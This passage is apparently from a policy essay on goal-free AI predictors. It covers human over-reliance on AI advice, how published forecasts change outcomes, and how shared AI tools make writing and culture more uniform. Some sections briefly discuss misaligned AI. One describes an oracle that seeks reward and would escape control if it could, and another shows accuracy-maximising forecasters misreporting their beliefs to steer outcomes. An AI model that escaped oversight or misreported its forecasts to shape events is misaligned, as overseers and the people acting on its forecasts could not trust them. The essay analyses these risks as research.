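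Showing people more of a tool's reasoning may not help them judge when to reject its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. With the simplest display, people followed 67.8 per cent of its correct advice and rejected 43.8 per cent of its wrong advice. With a richer display, they followed 77.4 per cent of the correct advice but rejected only 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice. They trusted the AI more but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Even if every rejection of wrong advice led to the right answer, people using the richer display would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, less often than if they had always followed the AI.

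Expertise gives some protection against AI errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring sessions, experienced tutors misjudged 66 per cent of the cases that the AI had labelled incorrectly, compared with 75.5 per cent for people recruited online.

Advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) asked 3,132 people about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could ask the AI. Only one experiment measured confidence. Among its participants with no money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and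 76 with it, while the share of correct answers was 28 per cent without AI and 10 per cent with it. An honest predictor would have given low probabilities for such details, and the experiments don't show how people would have responded to those.

Most proposed remedies for over-reliance, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026), either make people consider the evidence for themselves or help them judge how reliable the AI is. Both approaches have some support. *First Impressions* (2026) cites one study in which seeing a model's confidence helped people decide when to trust its estimates of house prices, and another in which guided reflection reduced over-reliance on AI in predicting diabetes. LawZero's predictor would help people judge its reliability by stating its confidence in every answer.

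The largest improvement with clear numbers came from combining payment with feedback. In Shaw and Nave's study, people who were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they had been right rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20.0 per cent, and followed slightly more of its right ones. Payment alone seems to help less. In one of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying for accuracy raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI from 2 to 8 per cent, while people without AI but with the same incentive gave that answer 41 per cent of the time. If feedback caused most of the improvement, the remedy would be least available where the ministry needs it, because nobody can tell an official whether she was right about the tax she rejected.

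Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied people who got no feedback. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always sound. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it over time, apparently because weighing each recommendation against their own opinion was tiring. So people don't always come to depend on a tool, even a good one. But when the AI withheld its advice at random on some decisions, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable kept accepting it, while those who thought they knew little tended to accept less. A tool that sometimes withholds advice could therefore make the most sceptical officials more likely to accept the advice it does give.

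The ministry could instead require officials to write down their own estimates before they open the forecast. This would keep their opinions more independent, and for questions whose outcomes become known, it would let the ministry estimate the two variances that the weighting formula needs. It would also take a lot of the officials' time, and if the tool was as accurate as its supplier promised, they would mostly learn that they should have followed it.

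## How forecasts change what they forecast

Suppose the finance ministry publishes an AI tool's forecast that a new tax will eliminate 20,000 jobs. Employers read it, expect a weak year and put off hiring. A year later 20,000 jobs have gone, and officials count the forecast as another success for the tool. If the ministry had not published the forecast, perhaps only 12,000 would have gone.

A performative prediction is a forecast whose publication changes the outcome it forecasts. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described one kind, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, retold in *Why do we need social singularity?*, customers wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Publishing a forecast can also make it less accurate. In an example from *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), drivers avoid a route because a navigation system has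 predicted congestion there.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be accurate. When the forecast is a single probability, the true chance can't be below a forecast of 0 per cent or above a forecast of 100 per cent. So if people's reactions change the true chance gradually as the forecast rises, at least one forecast must equal the true chance it produces.

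In 1976, Robert Lucas used this problem to criticize economic policy. A pattern in past data, such as a link between inflation and unemployment, depends partly on what people expected under past policies. The pattern may break down once a government relies on it and people notice.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. In the paper, θ stands for a model's settings, ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, the penalty for its error on a case z, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on the model's predictions. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution stays the same whichever model people use.

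A model θ_S is performatively stable if

θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S)

A model θ_O is performatively optimal if

θ_O = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is stable if it has the lowest loss of any model in the world that its own use produces, so retraining it on data from that world would not change it. Finding an optimal model means comparing how well each candidate would predict the world that its own use would produce. A candidate can therefore do well in this comparison by making the world easier to predict.

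Suppose shops stock more of a chair when the furniture company's tool forecasts that it will sell out, and that the true chance of selling out is 50 per cent plus 0.8 times the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. The only accurate forecast is then 50 per cent, but its average squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 100 per cent raises the true chance to 90 per cent, so it overstates the chance by ten points. Its average squared error is only 0.10, because nine chairs in ten now sell out.

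*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen even when there is only one stable model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forecaster that maximises an ordinary accuracy score will generally not report its real beliefs if its forecasts affect outcomes. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. Consequence invariance removes this incentive to misreport, so LawZero is looking for stable forecasts rather than optimal ones.

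The company could also retrain its tool every year on the sales that followed last year's forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far outcomes move when the model changes, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition means that raising the forecast by 10 points must move the true chance by less than 10. In the chair example, the true chance moves by 8. With retraining, a forecast that starts at 90 per cent therefore falls to 82, then to about 76 and 70, and eventually settles at 50. If people react strongly enough to move the true chance by 10 points or more, retraining may never settle.

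### A bank and a road

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a bank will fail this year. If the published chance is above 30 per cent, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank becomes 90 per cent likely to fail. Otherwise, it is 5 per cent likely to fail.

If the newspaper published a forecast of 20 per cent, the bank's true chance of failing would be 5 per cent, and if it published 50 per cent, the true chance would be 90 per cent, so both forecasts would be wrong. Forecasts of 5 and 90 per cent would both be accurate. The newspaper would therefore have an excellent record if it published 5 per cent for a hundred such banks, because about five would fail, but also if it published 90 per cent for all of them, because about 90 would fail.

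Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version where depositors react gradually, and the accurate forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under their formula, a newspaper that starts just below 60 per cent and keeps correcting its forecast drifts down to 10, and one that starts just above 60 drifts up to 90. Squared error is the same for 10 and 90, so it can't be used to choose between them. They prove in an appendix that an accurate forecast that lies between others, as 60 does here, never scores best under a strict accuracy score.

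In the simpler example, the forecast of 5 per cent has a squared error of 0.0475, lower than the 0.09 for the forecast that causes a run. This is only because the bank might survive a run. If a run made failure 99 per cent likely, a 99 per cent forecast that caused one would have an error of 0.0099, and a tool that minimised error would issue that forecast.

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. For example, drivers might avoid a road when the published chance of a jam is above 50 per cent, which makes the true chance 20 per cent, and use it otherwise, which makes the true chance 80 per cent. No published forecast would then be accurate, because a forecast of 80 makes the true chance 20 and a forecast of 20 makes it 80. A tool that reset its forecast each day to the previous day's true chance would alternate between 20 and 80 indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues use a very similar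 example to show that a stable model may not exist.

The trouble comes from the jump at 50 per cent. If the chance of a jam instead fell steadily as the forecast rose, equalling 80 per cent minus 0.6 times the forecast, a forecast of 50 per cent would be accurate. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that discrete jumps are common in practice.

The most accurate forecast for the road, in whole percentages, is a 50 per cent chance of a jam. With that forecast, the true chance is 80 per cent, so the forecast is off by 30 points. A forecast of 51 per cent would be off by 31 points, but the road would be jammed on 20 days in a hundred instead of 80. A tool optimized only for accuracy would therefore forecast 50 per cent, which is one point more accurate but leads to 60 more days of jams in a hundred.

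Randomizing forecasts partly solves this problem. If a website forecasts a 50 per cent chance of a jam on about half the days and 51 per cent on the others, there will be jams on about half the days. Anyone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest ten will find them accurate on average, and only someone who separates the 50s from the 51s will find a problem. Perdomo proves that random forecasts can pass a wide range of chosen tests, however abruptly people react. He also shows that forecasts can pass such tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a driver who reads "about 50 per cent" every morning learns nothing about which days to avoid.

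In the bank example, only two forecasts would prove accurate, and which one the tool gives depends on something other than accuracy, such as a line of code or last year's forecast. That factor largely determines whether the bank survives, even if the tool has no goal of causing either outcome.

### Forecasts that assume nobody reads them

One way to choose is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle that does this. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore does best by always giving the probability that would hold if nobody read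 its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a much more dangerous system than a goal-free tool, one that seeks reward and would escape if it could. But a goal-free tool could also predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast. They tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network forecast 6, it made 7.8. An accurate published forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would make when its forecasts went unread, but its published forecasts stayed wrong.

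A counterfactual oracle would do well in both of the earlier examples, assuming that depositors and drivers who see no forecast behave as they do after a low one. It would publish 5 per cent for the bank, and depositors would stay calm. It would publish 80 per cent for the road, drivers would stay away, and the chance of a jam would fall to 20 per cent. The road forecast would be off by 60 points but very useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of risks should defeat themselves in this way.

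If a weaker bank had a 40 per cent chance of failing without any forecast, the oracle would publish 40 per cent and start a run. It has no incentive to cause a run or to avoid one.

The method also gets harder to apply as people rely more on forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first may forecast what will happen once they read the second one's answer. It may also be hard to say what a ministry would do without a forecast if it has used one for every budget for ten years.

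### How LawZero's design chooses

LawZero's predictor does take the effects of its forecasts into account, since the design treats each release as an intervention. If R is the released forecast, Bengio and colleagues count a value q as consistent when

q = Q(y | x, do(R = q))

A forecast q is consistent if the predictor still gives probability q after allowing for the effects of releasing q. In the bank example, code outside the predictor could query it for the chance of failure if the newspaper published a forecast of 5, 30, 31 or 90 per cent. The predictor would return 5, 5, 90 and 90 per cent, so only 5 and 90 are consistent.

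In the training that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, developers only ask how probable an event would be if the predictor gave the answer q, for various values of q, while allowing that its actual answer may be different. The predictor therefore learns how forecasts affect events without being rewarded for choosing a particular forecast. The researchers say that getting accurate answers to these counterfactual questions is an open problem. It could be especially hard for a bank that has never had a 90 per cent forecast.

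The scaffold chooses which forecast to release. If several forecasts are consistent, it must use explicit, audited criteria. If none is, it can release the one with the smallest gap between the forecast and the probability that results from releasing it. In the road example, that forecast is 50 per cent, and jams are frequent.

Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If this means the most uncertain forecast, the forecaster would give the bank a 90 per cent chance of failure rather than 5 per cent, because 90 is closer to 50. Depositors would then withdraw their money, so the rule would probably cause the bank to fail, even though it is meant to avoid steering events.

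The table compares the rules, still assuming that people who see no forecast behave as they do after a low one.

| Rule | Forecast for the bank | Chance of failure | Forecast for the road | Chance of a jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap between forecast and truth | 5% or 90% (tie) | 5% or 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Lowest squared error | 5% | 5% | 50% | 80% |
| Most uncertain of the accurate forecasts | 90% | 90% | None | – |
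| What would happen if nobody read it | 5% | 5% | 80% | 20% |

LawZero's guardrail might block the 90 per cent forecast if its designers had listed bank failures as a harm, because withholding the forecast would leave the chance of failure at 5 per cent. But if the newspaper normally publishes a forecast every week, depositors might take a missing one as bad news and withdraw their money anyway.

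### Who writes the criteria

Bengio and colleagues list several acceptable criteria, including accuracy on past data, the size of the gap, and the predicted chance of a named harm. They don't try to settle what should count as a harm.

Preventing a bank failure is an easy case because nearly everyone wants the same outcome. The choice is harder when two towns are competing for a factory. If the predictor gives Northtown a 90 per cent chance of getting it, suppliers move there and the company follows. If it gives Southtown 90 per cent, the factory goes to Southtown. Both forecasts are accurate, and neither leads to more harm overall. Consequence invariance doesn't help, because a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat two accurate forecasts alike if they started out equally likely, so whoever writes the criterion for choosing between them decides which town gets the factory.

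A programmer could also make this decision without realising it. Suppose the scaffold tries forecasts from 0 per cent upwards and releases the first accurate one. If the newspaper asks whether the bank will fail, the scaffold stops at 5 per cent and the bank probably survives. If it asks whether the bank will survive, the accurate forecasts are 10 and 95 per cent, so the scaffold stops at 10. Depositors run, and the bank probably fails. Auditors could find this only if they knew to check how the wording of a question affects which forecast is released.

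A council or parliament could write the criteria instead. For the factory, it might favour the town with higher unemployment, or have the scaffold withhold the forecast until the company has decided. People would then still make the decision, but they would have to recognise that there was a decision to make before the forecast came out.

### When many institutions use one predictor

A forecast's influence depends on how many people act on it. In the chair example, a forecast of 100 per cent raised the chance of selling out from 50 to 90 per cent. If only a tenth of shops used the tool, and the effect shrank in proportion, the chance would rise only to 54 per cent. The tool can become much more influential as more shops use it, without any change to its code. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that firms whose predictions have this power can steer people towards outcomes that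 are more profitable for them. Such steering would be power concentration, since the goal belongs to the firm.

A forecast can also steer an outcome without anyone intending it. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges an applicant more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. Suppose a hundred lenders use the same predictor to assess shops in one town, and any one lender's decision has little effect on how many shops default. If most of the lenders lend, 5 per cent of the shops will default, but if most refuse, the shops can't refinance their debts and 60 per cent will default.

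The only accurate answer for the hundredth lender is about 60 per cent if the other 99 are refusing and about 5 per cent if they are lending. A scaffold that handles one question at a time will therefore find only one accurate answer each time, even though the hundred answers together could be accurate at either level. To choose the better level, the scaffold would have to coordinate all hundred answers, and its supplier would in effect be managing the town's credit. The rental software raised a similar problem, because the effect of a rent increase depends on whether other landlords raise their rents too.

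The consistency condition applies only to a single forecast released in response to a single query. A hundred forecasts could each meet it while the town's shops went bankrupt.

### The loop through later training data

Forecasts also affect the data later predictors learn from, because LawZero would let each new version learn from records of what followed earlier answers. Without those records, successive predictors would be increasingly out of date.

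Suppose that in another town 6 per cent of shops used to close each year, and about as many opened. Then lenders start charging shops more interest when the forecast is worse, and the closure rate becomes 4 per cent plus 0.7 times the forecast. A simple tool first forecasts 6 per cent from the old data, and 8.2 per cent of shops close. The next version forecasts 8.2 per cent, and 9.7 per cent close. The rate keeps rising until the forecast matches the outcome at 13.3 per cent.

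A LawZero predictor that accurately modelled the lenders' behaviour would forecast 13.3 per cent in the first year, because that is the only accurate forecast. It would therefore bring about the higher closure rate sooner than the cruder tool would.

Suppose also that at this rate new shops no longer replace the ones that close, so the centre attracts fewer customers. As a result, the fixed part of the closure rate rises each year, from 4 per cent to 4.5 and then 5, and the accurate forecast rises from 13.3 per cent to 15 and then 16.7. Each new predictor is trained on records of a town that earlier forecasts helped to make poorer, and its forecasts for that town are correct.

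The records can include the forecasts, so a later predictor might detect that the forecasts contributed to the decline. But if lenders used forecasts in every similar town, the records would contain little evidence of what would have happened without forecasts.

The predictor doesn't have a goal, even though the town moves steadily in one direction. Bengio and colleagues suggest that behaviour shows intention when it reliably reaches an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. If the government capped interest rates, a system that wanted the shops to close would look for another way to close them, while the predictor would forecast fewer closures. If lenders responded to bad forecasts by offering shops better terms, the same predictor would help reduce closures.

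Consequence invariance doesn't prevent this kind of drift, because decline and recovery aren't equally likely to begin with in a town where lenders raise interest rates after bad forecasts. The lenders' behaviour sets the direction of the drift, and an honest predictor's forecasts have to reflect that behaviour. The drift can also stop by itself. The closure rate would have stayed at 13.3 per cent without the loss of customers.

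Perdomo points out that when outcomes match the forecasts, someone looking only at the data might wrongly conclude that the predictor had no influence on them. Detecting that influence takes an experiment. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops a test for whether predictions change outcomes, but warns that one must first know where the recorded predictions came from. An expert or an earlier model may have made them, and may have given high forecasts to cases that were already in trouble.

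The size of these effects has to be measured, since it can't be worked out from the models here. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, tested retraining on real credit records but used a formula for how borrowers would react. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which forecasts can influence outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. A government could also withhold closure forecasts in randomly chosen towns. Lenders would have to agree to work without forecasts there, and any lender that secretly kept using them would have an advantage over the others.

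## Culture: how shared tools shape ideas and tastes

Suppose the couple with the daughter have to give a speech at her grandmother's eightieth birthday, and they ask an AI tool how to begin. It suggests a story about the grandmother's kitchen. They have a good one, and the speech goes better than the one they would have written alone. Thousands of other families ask a similar question that year, and many of them also open with a story about a kitchen.

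No family has any reason to complain, and few would notice the pattern. But if people also take a shared tool's suggestions about what to read, how to raise children and what to think of a new law, the tool could shape a culture without anyone wanting it to.

### Why ruinous customs tend to die out

Kulveit and colleagues count beliefs, practices, values, art and media as culture, and they treat all of it as evolving. Recipes, songs and ideologies compete to be copied. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them and others because they exploit human weaknesses, but all have needed people to pass them on. A sect that ruins its members' farms and health will lose out to its neighbours and eventually run out of members. This limits how harmful a custom can become, but only loosely, since many cruel customs have lasted for centuries.

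They worry that the limit will weaken once machines can produce, select and pass on culture themselves. Much of this worry doesn't apply to goal-free tools, because it involves AI companions, AIs that talk mostly to each other, artists who cater to AI audiences, and ideologies that AIs keep alive after their human followers have been harmed. With goal-free tools, every listener and believer is still a person, so a custom that destroyed its followers would disappear with them.

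Many people use the same AI tool to suggest ideas, edit drafts, summarise books and choose among options. This could indirectly weaken an old limit on harmful practices, which depends on communities being different. A town may give up a bad way of running its schools because the next town does it another way and the children there are happier. If both towns had followed the same tool's suggestion, neither could learn from the other.

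### How fast shared suggestions reduce variety

Give each family's speech a score x for how sentimental it is. Suppose that every time the families write a speech, they move a fifth of the way towards a suggestion s, which is the same for everyone:

x(next) = 0.8x + 0.2s

Each round shrinks the difference between any two families' speeches to 80 per cent of what it was. Variance depends on squared differences, so it falls to 0.8² = 64 per cent. After five rounds, about 11 per cent of the original variance is left, and the average speech has moved about two-thirds of the way to s. If s was already the average, the average stays the same and only the variance falls.

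New variety can offset the loss. If V is the variance and N is the amount that new ideas add in each round, then

V(next) = 0.64V + N

so N has to be 36 per cent of V just to keep V level. The table compares several ways of supplying variety. In the first four rows, the tool's suggestions centre on the families' starting average.

| | Variance left after five rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
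| Everyone gets the same suggestion | 11% | 0% |
| Each suggestion is halfway between the family's own style and the average | 35% | 0% |
| One family in ten never asks | 20% | 10% |
| New ideas add a tenth of the original variance each round | 36% | 28% |
| Two rival tools, one standard deviation either side of the average | 56% | 100% |
| Two rival tools, a fifth of a standard deviation either side | 13% | 4% |

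The second row shows what might happen if families described the grandmother in their prompts. Variety would still be lost, but more slowly. A tool that only helped each family express what it already wanted to say would not reduce variety at all. Having rival tools hardly helps unless they differ, in which case it helps a lot. Even then, the figure of 100 per cent overstates the benefit, because only two kinds of speech remain in the end.

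A predictor can also reduce variety without suggesting any designs. Suppose plainer chairs sell better, and every furniture designer sketches five chairs and makes the one that a shared tool predicts will sell best. If plainness follows a bell curve, it has about 45 per cent as much variance among the chosen chairs as among all the sketches. Features that buyers don't care about and that are unrelated to plainness vary as much as before.

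The pull of one fifth is an assumption. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed, and in 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed. So a pull of one fifth is not absurd, but a single change of answer doesn't show that the pull continues round after round.

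### Better stories that resemble each other

In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write short stories, some of them with plot ideas from GPT-4. The ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike, according to the summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). Some of the similarity came from the experiment's design. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) points out that everyone's ideas had been generated with the same prompt. In that follow-up study, a model from the company that made GPT-4 produced more varied ideas when asked to write them in the voices of different characters.

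Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People using AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity estimate is much less certain because it is based on only six of the 127 effect sizes.

Dong and Yakura (2026) tested the effects of AI suggestions and AI editing separately in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone, some first saw five AI-written metaphors, and some wrote their own metaphor and got AI help only with explaining it. The table shows how similar the average metaphor was to the rest of its group, so higher numbers mean less variety.

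| | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI helps explain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI suggestions reduced variety among both native and non-native speakers. The extra variety that non-native speakers brought almost vanished, though a direct test of that change was inconclusive. AI help with explanations left the metaphors about as varied as before, but the explanations themselves became more similar in style. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a related finding that AI help moves culturally distinct writing towards styles more common in the AI's output.

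A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing where they came from. AI suggestions raised ratings for aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points out of 100. For native speakers, they also raised ratings for novelty and surprise by about 5 points, mostly by improving the weakest metaphors. They made no clear difference to those ratings for non-native speakers. Writers who want good ratings therefore have a reason to take the suggestions, even though the collection as a whole gets duller.

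These were chat models, so some of the effect may come from training that goal-free tools would not have. In 2023 Padmakumar and He had people write essays alone, with a base model, or with a model tuned on human feedback, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026). *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports a loss of variety in this experiment, which came with the tuned model. But *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with inline suggestions stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing the tool's. They could do that with any tool that offers ideas, including one without goals. A predictor might be more uniform than a chatbot, because two people who gave it the same question and evidence would get exactly the same answer.

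### Whether other tools would supply variety

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. By this evidence, rival tools belong in the bottom row of the variance table.

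Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. They also found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs expressing quite different ideas passed the 0.8 mark because both answered the same request. In their own test, though, 604 of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models included a river. The models also produced 36 other comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

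*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) divided the diversity of a model's answers by the diversity of answers from people working alone, so that a score of 1 means equal variety. Three models scored below 1 on stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects. The lowest score was 0.18, for GPT-5.4's smartphone slogans. Telling the model to answer as people with various personalities raised this to about 0.93, so it could produce varied slogans but did not do so by default.

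Some users have a good reason to ask for something unusual, because a slogan is worth less if a rival has a similar one. In Azad and Baten's model, ten other users of the same tool remove 73 to 96 per cent of the value of being distinctive. An advertising agency would notice that loss and pay for something more unusual. Families who use the tool to write birthday speeches would not notice it, because their guests never hear the other families' speeches.

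Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) modelled how losing variety affects a culture over generations in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. Each learner copies the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short of that person, but a few do better, and the next generation copies those few. Let α be the typical shortfall and β the spread of results. Under the paper's assumptions about how skill varies, the difference in skill between a learner and the person they copied is 0.58β − α for the average learner and about 7.5β − α for the best of 1,000.

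In the paper's main comparison, using AI for advice cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent. Letting AI do most of the work cuts both by half. With α = 5 and β = 1, chosen only for illustration, the results are:

| | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| AI gives advice | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| AI does most of the work | −2.2 | +1.2 |

In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, a learner does best on average by letting AI do the work, but a group that does this improves only half as fast as one without AI. The strategy still takes over whenever people copy whoever is doing well. Groups that use AI for advice can persist if the boundaries between groups are strong.

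Goal-free tools mostly belong in the middle row, where the group improves faster than it would without AI. That result depends on advice reducing variety only slightly. With these numbers, if advice reduced the spread by more than about 13 per cent, the group would do worse than with no AI.

### Suggestions that move opinions

Suggestions can also change what people believe. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote, while software offered to finish their sentences in a way that favoured one side. Afterwards their opinions had moved towards that side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Even people who accepted none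 of the suggestions changed their opinions, and most participants didn't notice the slant. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people before or after the task made no difference.

The researchers added the slant deliberately, and an honest tool would not have one. But the participants were swayed without any flattery, so a goal-free tool might well sway them too if its suggestions leaned one way.

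A word processor's suggestions for finishing a sentence could lean one way even if every prediction behind them was accurate. Suppose 70 per cent of past essays on standardised tests supported the tests. An accurate predictor would give a 70 per cent probability that the next essay will too. If the word processor shows only the likeliest way to finish a sentence, nearly every suggestion will favour the tests, and a 70 per cent majority will look like a consensus. Its designers could avoid this by showing suggestions in proportion to their probability, or by showing none on political questions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* makes the wider point that a whole population's position could shift if many people use the same biased model.

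### When tools learn from text that tools helped write

Some of what people write with a tool's help becomes training data for later tools. Zhong and colleagues summarise research on "model collapse", in which models that learn largely from AI text lose variety and eventually produce errors and gibberish. Rare ideas are the most likely to disappear. If a model learns from 1,000 texts that an earlier model generated, and an idea appears in one text in 1,000 on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the texts contains it. If none does, later models that learn only from such texts won't recover the idea.

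Accurate tools would not collapse into gibberish, and LawZero's predictor is meant to record who made a statement, which would help to distinguish human text from AI text. Writing could still lose variety in a milder way. If people have come to write more alike, accurate predictions of their writing will reflect that, and so will suggestions based on those predictions. There is some evidence of the first step, in which people's writing becomes more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports that Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing simpler and more uniform but left the core content the same. This doesn't show that later tools then made people's writing even more uniform.

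Kulveit and colleagues give a stranger example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the character entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models now adopt the role after a few lines of prompting. Sydney was a personality, but a phrase or a plot that tools reproduce easily could spread in the same way, without any tool preferring it.

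### Recommender systems

Much public worry about machines and culture is about recommender systems, which choose the next video or post. Kulveit and colleagues mention that these systems have already made content more addictive. A system trained to raise engagement learns from how long people keep watching after it makes a choice. Because that is an effect of its output, the system fails consequence invariance, and even good studies of its harms are not evidence about goal-free tools.

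A library could instead use a program trained on a fixed archive to predict how likely a reader is to finish a given book. This program would be close to a goal-free tool, as long as the library doesn't choose between versions of it by their results. If a video company used the same kind of program to play whatever people would watch longest, the goal would be the company's, as with the chair orders.

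Musicians and writers already cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms. They would probably do the same with AI tools that have no goals, because this effect comes from people's own choices. They would have just as much reason to cater to a tool that only predicts what listeners will finish.

### Who steers culture

People might still steer culture with their money, whatever tools they use. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that AI will probably produce most culture, and that the old limit on harmful customs will disappear once societies can run without human labour. But he argues that people who keep their wealth will dominate demand, so producers will have to make what those people want. He also expects that people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly, while those who choose more wisely will do well and gain status, leading others to copy them.

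Jan Kulveit replied under the post that this takes people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture strongly influences what buyers want. His example was anonymous accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for a small income. He said these accounts influence right-wing discussion in the United States, and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answered that people will own the AIs that produce culture, and that ideas that were bad for Musk have generally reduced his influence.

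Kulveit's example is good evidence that money doesn't protect anyone from other people's ideas. But people run those accounts, so the example shows some people influencing others. A tool without goals has no message of its own to spread, but it could still shape preferences in the way Kulveit describes. Children who grow up with kitchen stories may come to expect them, and demand would then match what the tool had been suggesting.

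Davidson's point about demand is stronger for goal-free tools than for AI in general, because a tool that only advises doesn't earn or spend anything. His point about status is weaker, because it would work against an addiction, which friends and employers can see, but not against a loss of variety, which leaves nobody visibly worse off. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, the writers who took AI suggestions got better ratings, so anyone copying the most successful writers would be copying those who used AI.

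Another participant in the discussion made a more hopeful argument. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, even though he was hostile to it, because few writers were as witty. If AI makes wit easy to produce, a cause with 1 per cent of its opponents' money might produce writing about as engaging as theirs. Goal-free tools could also help dissenters do this, for example by predicting which of their arguments would convince readers.

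People can come to share tastes without losing control. Printing made spelling much more uniform, but people still disagreed about much else. It matters more whether people who dislike the usual way of doing something can still think of another and persuade others to try it. The one family in ten that never asks a tool would help by showing an alternative, especially if some of the other families heard its speeches.

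## The economy and the state: who loses influence when tools replace human work

People can persuade others more easily when they have some money or do a job that somebody needs done. Suppose twelve people at a furniture company used to plan stock, prices and deliveries, and with a good forecasting tool two people can do it all. The other ten look for work elsewhere. Until they find it, they spend less and have no work to withhold by going on strike.

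### From wages to what gets made

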